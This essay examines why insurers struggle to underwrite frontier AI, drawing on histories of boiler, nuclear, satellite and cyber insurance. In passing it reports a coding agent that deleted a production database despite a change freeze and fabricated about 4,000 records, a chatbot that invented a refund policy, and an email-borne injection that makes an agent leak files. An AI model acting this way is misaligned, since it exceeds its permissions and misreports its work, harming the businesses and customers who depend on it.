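# The Information Gap Between Insurers and AI Developers in Underwriting Frontier AI

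## What it takes to underwrite a frontier AI system

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. Insurers have underwritten merchant ships since the Middle Ages, and they later began to underwrite factories, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Businesses now want them to underwrite frontier AI, which includes the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that other firms build on them. A handful of companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models. Many of the products are agents, AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, work out a plan and carry it out with little or no supervision. An agent might place orders, move money or change software.

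The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90% wanted cover designed for AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a policy paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Insurers have mostly held back from offering such cover, and many have filed forms that let them exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies.

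A common explanation is that insurers price only what they understand deeply, and that here the buyer has that understanding. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, quotes Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Insurers' own accounts support this explanation. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and, as CSIS reports, conceded that most answers were based on opinion because underwriters collect little data on how their clients use AI.

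The word "deeply" may ask too much, though. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a sceptical lesson from cyber insurance, and elsewhere they have argued that insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's technical risk from another's. Yet they also expect insurers to set serviceable premiums from facts that anyone can check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sector it sells to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts both points. He agrees that nearly all the relevant expertise sits inside the AI industry, and thinks crude proxies can still keep claims in line with premiums. What they cannot do is reward the careful company over the careless one. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI cover and so has a stake in the idea that better technical underwriting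 will open the market.)

### Who buys the cover

Three kinds of company in the AI supply chain need insurance for frontier AI. Frontier developers train the models and face claims from people who say a model harmed them, including claims over copyright, defamation and deaths. The sums can be very large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Product makers, such as the coding company Cursor and the legal software company Harvey, build on a developer's model and answer to their customers when the product goes wrong. Deployers, such as banks, hospitals and airlines, use AI in their own business.

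*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the AI insurance market whose lead author is the same Trout, gives examples from the lower two levels. A coding agent from Replit, a product maker, had been told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records. Air Canada, a deployer, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Such losses vary widely in size, and Air Canada's was only 812 Canadian dollars.

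All three kinds of buyer can suffer a first-party loss, which is damage to their own systems, data or income, and can incur liability, which is a debt to someone they have harmed. Product makers and deployers also depend on the developer, so their business may stop if the developer's model goes offline.

Supply contracts shift much of the cost of a model's failure from developers to their customers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. A product maker that spends $300,000 a year on access to a model and loses $10 million because the model failed could recover at most $300,000. Developers commonly protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of injury, discrimination or fraud.

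### The policies already in force

Most companies in this chain already hold several kinds of business insurance, and an AI loss could reach any of them.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | An AI loss that might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury and property damage to outsiders | An agent that controls a warehouse machine injures a visitor |
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of responding | An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the company's agent leaks customer files |
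| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' losses from faulty technology products or services | A coding agent introduces a bug that stops a client's sales |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers breached their duties or misled investors | Shareholders sue over careless statements about what the company's AI can do |

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that lawyers can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and that each description leads to a different policy. Coverage is called silent when a policy neither explicitly grants nor excludes cover for AI losses. For example, an old errors-and-omissions policy that never mentions AI may still cover losses from a coding agent's bug. Silence tends to favour the buyer, since courts usually read ambiguous insurance contracts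 against the insurer, but the insurer has charged nothing for the risk. Affirmative coverage names AI losses, and the insurer charges for them. An example is a policy that explicitly covers claims arising from a chatbot's false statements.

The shares of AI coverage that are affirmative, silent or excluded depend on what one counts. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 pairings where insurers had taken some visible position, they classed about 53% as affirmative, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. Trout and colleagues estimated that silent coverage accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. These figures are compatible because Leung and colleagues used public materials such as product pages, which show what insurers advertise, and an insurer can advertise a policy that it has sold to very few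 people.

### One application, from submission to signature

A hypothetical company sells retailers an AI agent that handles complaints and issues refunds. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model. A large retailer refuses to sign a contract without proof of insurance, so the company asks its broker, who represents the company, to find $10 million of cover. The broker sends underwriters a submission that describes the agent and lists the company's revenue, customers and past losses.

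Managing general agents are specialist firms that underwrite on behalf of insurers, who supply the capital. They dominate affirmative AI cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Armilla, for instance, sells AI liability policies backed by insurers that include Chaucer and Axis.

The underwriter first decides whether to quote at all. Revenue and sector are easy to establish. The harder questions, several of which Trout and colleagues list, include whether the client's AI agent recommends refunds or issues them, what refund amount requires a person's approval, who in the company is responsible for AI risk, and whether that person can explain the safeguards. Cyber underwriters can check some answers by scanning a client's network from outside, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* notes that a scan doesn't show an agent's authority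 or approval thresholds. Clients are also reluctant to share internal data because they fear the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute.

If an underwriter cannot tell safer applicants from riskier ones, the result is adverse selection, in which riskier applicants buy cover and safer ones leave. A company whose staff must approve each refund its AI agent proposes will find a price based on average risk too high and go without cover, while a company that lets its agent pay refunds freely will see the same price as a good deal and buy it.

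Next comes the price, which starts from the expected loss. This is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added up over the policy period. Suppose the underwriter sees a 10% chance of paying $500,000 during the year, for a run of mistaken refunds, and a 1% chance of paying the full $10 million, for a serious leak of shoppers' data. The expected loss is

0.10 × $500,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $150,000.

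The underwriter adds a loading to the expected loss to cover costs, capital, uncertainty and profit. With a loading of $100,000, the premium is $250,000. If the true chance of the serious leak is 2%, one percentage point higher than assumed, the expected loss rises to $250,000 and uses up the entire loading. The applicant's engineers, who have watched the agent fail in testing, may have a fair idea which figure is closer. An underwriter who doesn't can charge more to be safe. In the interview with Rosanes, Pocock warns that insurers without independent access to models will load for uncertainty instead of actual risk, and that everyone's costs will rise.

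Then the underwriter settles the exclusions, the clauses that remove named kinds of loss from coverage. The most awkward one concerns the model the agent runs on. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply over 80% of deployments. If the managing general agent has sold 200 policies of $10 million each to companies that use the same model, one defect in that model could in the worst case cost $2 billion. This is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the developer's model, at least for now. That is prudent for the insurer, but it would leave the refund company to bear nearly all of such a loss, because its supplier has already capped its own liability.

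The limit is the most the policy will pay. A policy usually has one limit for the whole year and often a lower one for each claim, and the buyer covers the first part of every loss as a deductible. Limits depend partly on capacity, the amount of loss that insurers have the capital to bear. A $10 million limit is obtainable for a refund agent, since a few specialists already advertise AI policies of $25 million to $50 million. Capacity is a much bigger obstacle for the developer that trained the model. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for such companies.

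The insurers behind the managing general agent will probably pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Sometimes they do this policy by policy, but often the reinsurer takes a share of a whole class of business under a treaty agreed in advance. A reinsurer that bears half of every claim on those 200 policies would bear half of the $2 billion, so it has good reason to insist on the exclusion for model defects. If it does, the underwriter is not entirely free to choose the policy wording.

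Once insured, a buyer has less reason to prevent losses because someone else will pay for them, a problem known as moral hazard. The refund company might drop its human approval step because customers find it slow. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a mathematical study of insurance for AI agents, describes how insured users may put agents into higher-stakes work and how a fully insured provider has less reason to spend on safety. The deductible helps a little, as do checks during the term. The underwriter might require the company to keep the approval step, repeat its safety tests every quarter and report any change of model. An annual questionnaire would miss most changes during the term, because the agent in use at renewal may differ greatly from the one in the submission.

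### Three problems that look alike

When an underwriter turns down an AI company, people tend to say that insurers do not understand the technology. This claim can mean three different things.

An information gap exists when the buyer knows something about its own risk that the insurer does not. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and its engineers found that testers could talk the agent into an unauthorised payment in 3 of every 100 attempts. That finding would change the premium, but the underwriter has not seen it. Disclosure, independent testing and audits can close this kind of gap. When the applicant is a product maker or deployer, though, the frontier developer holds some of the important facts, so the applicant can answer every question honestly and the underwriter can still lack them.

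The information gap can also be shared uncertainty, where neither the insurer nor the AI developer knows the answer. Nobody can yet say how courts will divide blame between a product maker and its model supplier, or how an agent will behave on a model that does not exist yet. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so loss records quickly become outdated. More disclosure will not reduce this uncertainty, but research, pooled incident reports and modelling of possible disasters might. In the meantime, insurers can exclude the risks from the policy. They can sometimes cover such risks despite the uncertainty. Trout concludes from four case studies that insurers have priced "known unknowns" fairly well, meaning risks they had recognised but could not measure precisely, such as accidents at nuclear plants. The ruinous losses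 came from dangers that hardly anyone had considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 2001. Four cases are few, but they suggest that recognising a danger matters more than measuring it exactly.

The third possibility is that the loss is too large for insurers to cover, even if everyone understood it perfectly. Suppose all parties agreed that a developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A large technology company could pay the expected loss of $100 million a year, but no insurer could pay the claim. Trout estimates that the biggest buyers in any industry can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually nothing for AI disasters above $50 billion. Only more capital would help, from developers insuring one another, investors or a government guarantee.

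The three problems overlap. An underwriter who cannot see how bad the worst case might be has to hold more capital against it, so an information gap also reduces capacity. CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to fix. That seems right for pricing and for ordinary limits. Better information would help much less with the $100 billion loss, because insurers would still lack the capital to cover it, even if they could measure the shortfall more precisely. Conversely, if the real trouble is concealed carelessness, a government guarantee without inspections would leave taxpayers paying for conduct that an audit might have caught.

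## How much insurers knew when they first covered new technologies

Insurers mostly began covering new technologies before they understood them deeply. They already insured buildings when the owners began to wire them for electricity, and they covered satellites, nuclear reactors and computer breaches with few or no past losses to learn from.

Pricing the average customer correctly and telling careful customers from careless ones are different skills. Much of the disagreement about the historical record arises because some people mean the first skill and others the second.

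### Boilers, wiring and anaesthesia

Steam boilers come closest to the order the claim predicts, because engineers had a fair general understanding of why they exploded before anyone sold boiler insurance. Explosions were common in the nineteenth century, and for decades people disagreed about the cause, some blaming strange gases and others the will of God. Experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in the 1830s pointed to causes such as low water and too much pressure. But only a boiler's owner and fireman were in a position to know the state of that particular boiler, and often they didn't. Manufacturers in Manchester formed an association in the 1850s to inspect their members' boilers, and British companies soon sold inspection and insurance together. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866, the year after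 boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people.

Hartford's inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and returned during the policy. Much of the premium paid for these visits rather than for claims, so the owner was largely buying an engineer's opinion, backed by insurance in case it was wrong. In 1866 the company had no long record of losses to price from, but it could inspect the boilers itself, and boilers change slowly enough that occasional visits were sufficient.

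An ordinary fire policy paid for a fire whatever had started it, so insurers took on the hazard of electricity as soon as their customers installed lamps and wiring. This would now be called silent coverage. Manufacturers knew more than insurers about the equipment, but few had tested it methodically for fire risk. Trout and colleagues recount that in 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. An underwriter who saw the UL mark on a fitting no longer needed to understand the fitting itself. No law required the mark, but insurers and wholesale buyers came to treat it as the test of an acceptable product, and electrical codes later required certification by UL or a similar body for some equipment.

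Trout and colleagues also give a modern example. UL published a standard in 1996 for a device that cuts the current when electricity arcs across a damaged wire, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Insurers no longer funded UL by then, so this is better evidence for product testing than for the influence of insurers. It is limited evidence even for testing, because much else changed in American houses over those 23 years.

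Malpractice insurers covered anaesthetists for decades before they knew much about why patients died under anaesthesia. Each insurer held files on the claims it had settled, and each hospital knew about its own accidents, but nobody had read them all together. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project, which collected confidential files on finished cases and looked for patterns in them. The findings became recommended practices, and doctors who adopted them got premium cuts of 15 to 25%.

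Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. Premiums also fell, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose.

It is harder to say how much of this the insurers caused. Trout and colleagues write that the project, together with the work of mutual insurers, is widely seen as a major driver. The timing fits, but pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, also spread through operating theatres in the 1980s, along with carbon dioxide monitors, better drugs and new professional standards. Deaths would probably have fallen a long way without any discount. The claims files helped doctors see which accidents they could prevent, and the discount gave them a reason to hurry, but neither seems enough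 to explain a tenfold fall. The insurers also had an advantage that not every insurer has, because good practice in anaesthesia is often as easy to check as whether a monitor is in the room.

### Satellites and the losses of 1984

Satellite insurers had no laboratory and hardly any claims records. In 1965 they covered the communications satellite Early Bird against damage before launch and liability to third parties, but not against a failed launch. They began covering launches in 1968. Underwriters from the aviation market wrote most of the business and relied on what the manufacturers and launch agencies told them. Even the engineers had little data, because a new rocket or motor might have flown only a few times.

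In February 1984 the space shuttle *Challenger* released two communications satellites, Westar 6 and Palapa B2, but the motors meant to lift them to higher orbits failed within a week of each other. Insurers paid about $180 million. Both satellites used the same type of motor, which had a weakness that its short run of earlier successful flights had not revealed. Another large insured loss followed in June, when a rocket failed to place an Intelsat satellite in its proper orbit.

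Launch premiums had been below 10% of the insured value. Over the next two years they rose to 20% or more, and some insurers left the market. The insurers that stayed now owned the two stranded satellites, so they paid for shuttle astronauts to retrieve them in November 1984 and later resold them.

Insurers priced early satellite coverage too low, and they found out quickly because a satellite in the wrong orbit is impossible to hide. Everyone in the market saw the same failures at the same time, which does not happen with most computer breaches.

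### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear insurers of the 1950s had even less information. Congress opened nuclear energy to private companies in 1954, and underwriters soon received inquiries about liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, Butler recalls that a $5 million limit was then "a big deal" and guesses that insurers worldwide could together have offered at most $20 million for a single risk.

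Almost all knowledge of reactor accidents came from government installations. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of them, appointed a study group of leading insurers, who toured the sites and received a briefing on all the available information. This closed most of the information gap, but the insurers and the Commission were still uncertain how likely or how harmful an accident would be. A report that the Commission published in March 1957 gave experts' guesses about the chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year. Some of the experts declined to give any number. A complete meltdown might kill nobody, or it might kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property.

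By 1959, 246 insurers had nonetheless joined two pools that together offered $60 million of cover for each nuclear reactor. The larger pool accepted members that would risk as little as $25,000 per site. Butler describes rate-setting as largely "flying by the seat of your pants".

Insurers relied heavily on policy terms to make up for what they didn't know. Each policy had a single limit for its entire life, legal costs counted against that limit, and damage to property at the site was not covered. The member companies excluded nuclear accidents at such facilities from their ordinary liability policies, so that one accident could not lead to claims under both kinds of policy. Above the insurers' $60 million, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided up to $500 million of government indemnity and ruled out liability beyond that. The insurers still took a considerable risk. The larger pool expected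 to collect between $500,000 and $1 million in premiums in 1959, and one full loss would have cost it $46.5 million, or at least 46 years of premiums at that rate.

Insurers' gamble on nuclear power looked sound for two decades. The insurance brokers Deitchman and King wrote in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* (1976) that the nuclear industry's safety record had justified insurers' early confidence. But in March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

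### How the insurers' odds compared with the government's

Nuclear insurers did not publish their odds of an accident, so other people worked them out from premiums. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, did this in 1973 for a licensing hearing that happened to concern Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of cover on a typical reactor, and the price fell as the cover rose, until it levelled off at $1,000 for each $1 million between $40 million and the $95 million limit. Denenberg assumed that 42% of the premium went on expenses, which left 58% for losses. For the top layer of cover, that gives

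$1,000 × 0.58 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.00058,

or about 1 chance in 1,700 per reactor per year. Insurers who sold that cover would break even if accidents of that size happened about once in 1,700 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

The government's figures were far lower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

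Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* uses the accident to compare the risk implied by insurers' premiums with the government's estimate. The accident was not severe in terms of damage claims, which insurers had settled for $25 million when the paper appeared. The government's Reactor Safety Study implied that an accident causing that much damage would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, and the premiums of 1973 implied once in about 1,060. It happened after about 500. Compared with that, the premiums understated the risk by a factor of about two and the government's study by a factor of 66. A single accident gives little support to any estimate but is better evidence against one. Wood calculates that if the government's figure had been right, there was only a 1.5% chance of seeing such an accident so soon.

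People today usually quote a different figure, roughly 1 serious incident in 400 reactor-years. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes this estimate to insurers and offers it as a sign that their pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s". *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a consultants' report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, derived the figure from 1981 premiums. The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor, of which about 70% was available for losses, and the consultants assumed that a major accident would cost the insurers between $73 million and $93 million. Dividing the amount available for losses by the assumed cost gives odds of roughly 1 in 280 to 1 in 350. After allowing for investment income and refunds,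 and after a similar exercise with property insurance, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

By 1981, insurers had seen the accident at Three Mile Island. The larger American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years by then, with one accident of this kind, so anyone could have calculated the 1 in 400 figure. It therefore doesn't show what insurers knew in the 1970s. It also measures something different from the government's 1 in 20,000, as the table shows, and Chernick and colleagues caution that the two are not strictly comparable.

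| Source of the odds | What they count | Odds per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | A core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | An accident with about $25 million of damage | 1 in 33,000 |
| Premiums charged in 1973 | An accident with about $25 million of damage | 1 in 1,060 |
| Premiums charged in 1981 | An accident that costs insurers heavily | 1 in 400 |
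| Operating record to March 1979 | The Three Mile Island accident | 1 in 500 |

The comparison with 1973, before the accident, is therefore the better evidence for the insurers, and it still favours them by a wide margin. Trout also cites a 1992 retrospective study, based on actual events, which found that the more pessimistic odds were more accurate. But American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melt, whereas odds of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would predict about ten accidents on the scale of Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the plant operators, who began to pool incident data and inspect one another's plants. If that is right, the insurers' estimate was close for the reactors of the 1970s, which then became safer.

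The government's method partly explains why insurers' judgement did so well without loss data. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of each sequence of failures that its experts could think of. Any sequence they left out made the total too low, and nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. An insurer setting a price doesn't have to rely on such a list. Wood adds that insurers have a reason to guess carefully, because they profit from good guesses and lose money on bad ones.

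According to the manager of the nuclear pools, no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The top layer cost exactly that in 1973, so Denenberg's figure of 1 in 1,700 may reflect a minimum charge for committing capital rather than how risky insurers thought reactors were. His method also assumes that insurers earned no unusual profit and wanted no reward for bearing risk. If either assumption is false, the insurers' own estimate of the odds was lower than the premiums suggest.

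The pools could also charge high prices out of caution without losing customers, because the law obliged operators of large plants to carry as much liability cover as private insurers would sell, and the pools had no serious competitor. Insurers that compete with one another, and whose customers can go without cover, cannot count on keeping customers at high prices.

The nuclear insurers later built expertise. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the joint body that now provides the cover, inspect each site and can add surcharges to its premium. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. Insurers have also passed less of the risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence. Although this experience improved the pricing of each plant, the most that insurers will cover at one site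 has barely risen since 1957, after inflation.

### Cyber insurance and the ransomware shock

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with AI insurance. Cyber insurers also deal with software that changes quickly, customers who would rather hide failures, and a few big suppliers whose breakdown could affect all customers at once. But cyber risks come mainly from deliberate attackers, whereas AI systems also fail by accident.

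Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in the United States to require companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who received these notices began to sue. By 2015, according to a survey cited in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), an average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 for notices. Insurers offered to pay the legal bills. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that most early policies covered data breaches and little else, because the law had made those incidents public and so created at least some record of them.

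Until then, insurers' behaviour largely fit the claim. Then they extended their cover to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, and to other attacks that companies had no general duty to report. Nobody had a good count of these attacks. The customer's technical staff knew more about its defences than the insurer did, though rarely everything, and attackers kept changing their methods.

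Insurers tried to find out what the customer knew by sending a questionnaire. They asked whether the company encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly and had a plan for dealing with an attack. They also asked whether it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have a few forgotten accounts that opened with a password alone. Most insurers ended up basing the premium on the customer's revenue and industry instead.

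Insurers kept their questions shallow because they were competing for business. Brokers and customers wanted a quick, unintrusive process, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that many insurers stuck with questionnaires, despite having more accurate methods, to avoid upsetting clients. Insurers might have learned from claims what the questionnaires missed, but each tended to guard its claims data as an advantage over its rivals. Trout and colleagues note that insurers did not always share data even where exemptions from antitrust law allowed it. The lawyers that insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the findings, so an insurer could pay for an attack without learning how to prevent another.

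A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Prices remained volatile through 2021, and some companies that wanted cover could no longer afford it.

### Whether cyber insurers learned to price security

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would work out from their claims which safeguards prevented attacks, and charge less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this never happened. Insurers did not know about incidents that companies kept quiet, could not judge a customer's security from a form, and had no solid evidence about which safeguards mattered most. They based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security often paid about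 the same as a similar company that didn't.

Trout looks at the totals instead and finds that insurers priced cyber risk fairly well. He uses the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, and gives 40 to 60% as the usual target. In 2017, two worldwide attacks caused large insured losses, about $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya. American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies had loss ratios above 100%. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

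These figures show that cyber insurance made money, but they are weaker evidence that insurers understood the risk. A ratio of 32.4% is below the 40% at which Trout himself begins to suspect overpricing, and insurers that charge far more than they expect to lose can profit even if their estimates are poor. NotPetya is also an imperfect test, because much of the loss fell on property insurers. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. As Trout acknowledges, cyber insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and with low limits for catastrophes. Good overall results are also little evidence that insurers could distinguish one customer's risk from another's.

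The two sides also read the ransomware shock differently. Trout treats the losses of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the pandemic, when people worked from home on poorly secured connections, and notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic explains some of the losses, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims from 2019, before it began. In the later blueprint, Trout and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the market. While cover was cheap and plentiful, insurers competed for customers and lacked the leverage to demand better security. They argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had insisted on minimum requirements, multi-factor authentication might have spread years earlier and lessened the impact of the attacks.

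Insurers changed their practices after the shock. Many now refuse to cover a company without multi-factor authentication, and Trout describes a consensus on requiring a few such controls, including software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers also scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from specialist technology firms and the cloud companies that host the systems. In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which pools its members' data and shares its analysis with them. In 2022, twenty years after California's breach law, Congress ordered operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks.

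This is real learning, though most of it concerns the minimum security to require. An insurer may have good reason to reject applicants without multi-factor authentication and still not know how much less to charge a company whose security goes far beyond the minimum. As late as 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that most premiums depended on revenue and industry, and Trout's reply does not dispute this. He argues that crude premiums still do some good, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more.

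The market has also stayed small. Worldwide premiums had only just reached $16 billion when Trout and colleagues wrote, and insurers passed half of that to reinsurers. Among businesses with cyber cover, insurance paid for 28% of the losses in an average breach. CSIS estimates that the market took roughly 20 years to mature, and argues that it still lacks the means of verification that underwriters need to curb risk as well as price it.

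### Which version of the claim survives

Insurers have not always understood a technology deeply before covering it. The members of the nuclear pools of 1957 sold cover even though they knew that nobody could state the odds.

They had recognised the danger, though, and capped their potential losses. The pandemic shows how much such recognition matters, because it struck different kinds of insurers at once. Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years, and Trout finds that they came through fairly well. Property insurers had not imagined long lockdowns and lost heavily on policies that pay when a business has to close. Many believed they had excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise. Better statistics on ordinary losses would not have helped much, either with the pandemic or with the attacks of September 2001, which insurers had covered at no extra charge.

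Insurers have rewarded careful customers only where somebody gave them a cheap and reliable way to check that care. Boiler inspections, the UL mark, operating-theatre monitors and engineers' ratings of nuclear plants all provided one. Cyber insurers had nothing comparable for most of two decades, and during that time they set prices by customers' size and sector. So a lack of expertise need not stop insurers from opening a market in AI cover, but it is likely to reduce any reward for safety.

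Even this calls for caution, because most of these technologies are ones that insurers eventually covered. A market that never opened because underwriters found the risk too obscure would leave few records. The nuclear case shows a partial refusal. Insurers offered $60 million in coverage based on a guess, and Butler openly acknowledged that the full hazard was more than they could handle.

How fast insurers learn may also matter more for AI than for earlier technologies, because AI loss records go out of date faster. A boiler inspector's report stayed roughly true until the next visit, and anaesthetists could learn from claims that were years old because operations had not changed much. Cyber risks kept changing, and insurers took about 20 years to learn about them.

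## What AI developers know that insurers do not, and what neither knows

An AI insurer can hardly spend twenty years learning from claims, so it will want to learn from people who already know the technology, most of whom work for the companies that train the models. Frontier developers test a model before they release it, watch how customers use it and investigate its failures, but they keep most of the results to themselves. Outsiders learn the rest mainly from system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a major new model to describe what it can do and how it performed in safety tests. In a risk report, the developer argues that the models it has in use at a given date pose an acceptably low danger.

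### An inventory for the underwriter

| What the developer holds | Why an underwriter would want it | What becomes public | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluations | To see how often a model fails at a task, and how badly | Selected results in system cards, summaries in risk reports | From release day to several months later |
| Incident and near-miss logs | To count failures that never led to a claim | Incidents that the company chooses to disclose or must report by law | Weeks or months, and for most near misses never |
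| Usage data | To turn a count of failures into a rate | Occasional totals, such as messages per day | At irregular intervals |
| Training data records | To judge the exposure to copyright and privacy claims | General descriptions, plus whatever lawsuits uncover | Often years |
| Safeguard failure rates | To see how often an attack or a forbidden request gets through | Results of chosen tests on the version about to go on sale | At release, though attackers keep changing their methods |
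| Models not yet released | To foresee what customers will be running before the policy ends | Little before the launch | Weeks or months, and some models never come out |

Developers publish many evaluation results, but their safety arguments often rely on results that outsiders cannot see. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It noted that the company relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was a particular weakness, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

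Outside checks also arrive late. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, the newest agents by then could complete tasks almost twice as long as the reviewed models could.

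An underwriter needs usage data because a number of failures means little without the number of tasks behind it. Trout and colleagues describe an attempt by AIUC to estimate both from public sources, such as incident databases, daily message counts and spending figures. Between 2023 and 2025 its index of incidents doubled each year, which makes a fourfold rise over two years. Its index of usage grew 4.5-fold each year, or about twentyfold. Incidents per unit of use therefore changed by a factor of

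4 ÷ 20.25 ≈ 0.20,

a fall of about 80%. That would be good news for insurers, but Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too few years to support strong conclusions. The index also leaves out every failure that nobody reported. A developer could do the same sum for a single model from its own records.

Even with the victim's full cooperation, an insurer would not detect AI's role in some incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a weakness in software and write a program that exploits it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, though the tool's developer might still have the conversation in its logs.

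Training records matter because liability can depend on where a company got its data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement concerned books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and its staff knew about the downloads years before a court described them. Safeguards are a little easier to study from outside. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were about equally capable, apparently because some companies had built better safeguards. But researchers can run such tests only on models they can use, and only for the attacks they think of.

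Unreleased models are what an underwriter is most likely to overlook. A policy signed in January may by autumn cover agents running on a model that only the developer's staff could use when the policy was signed. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

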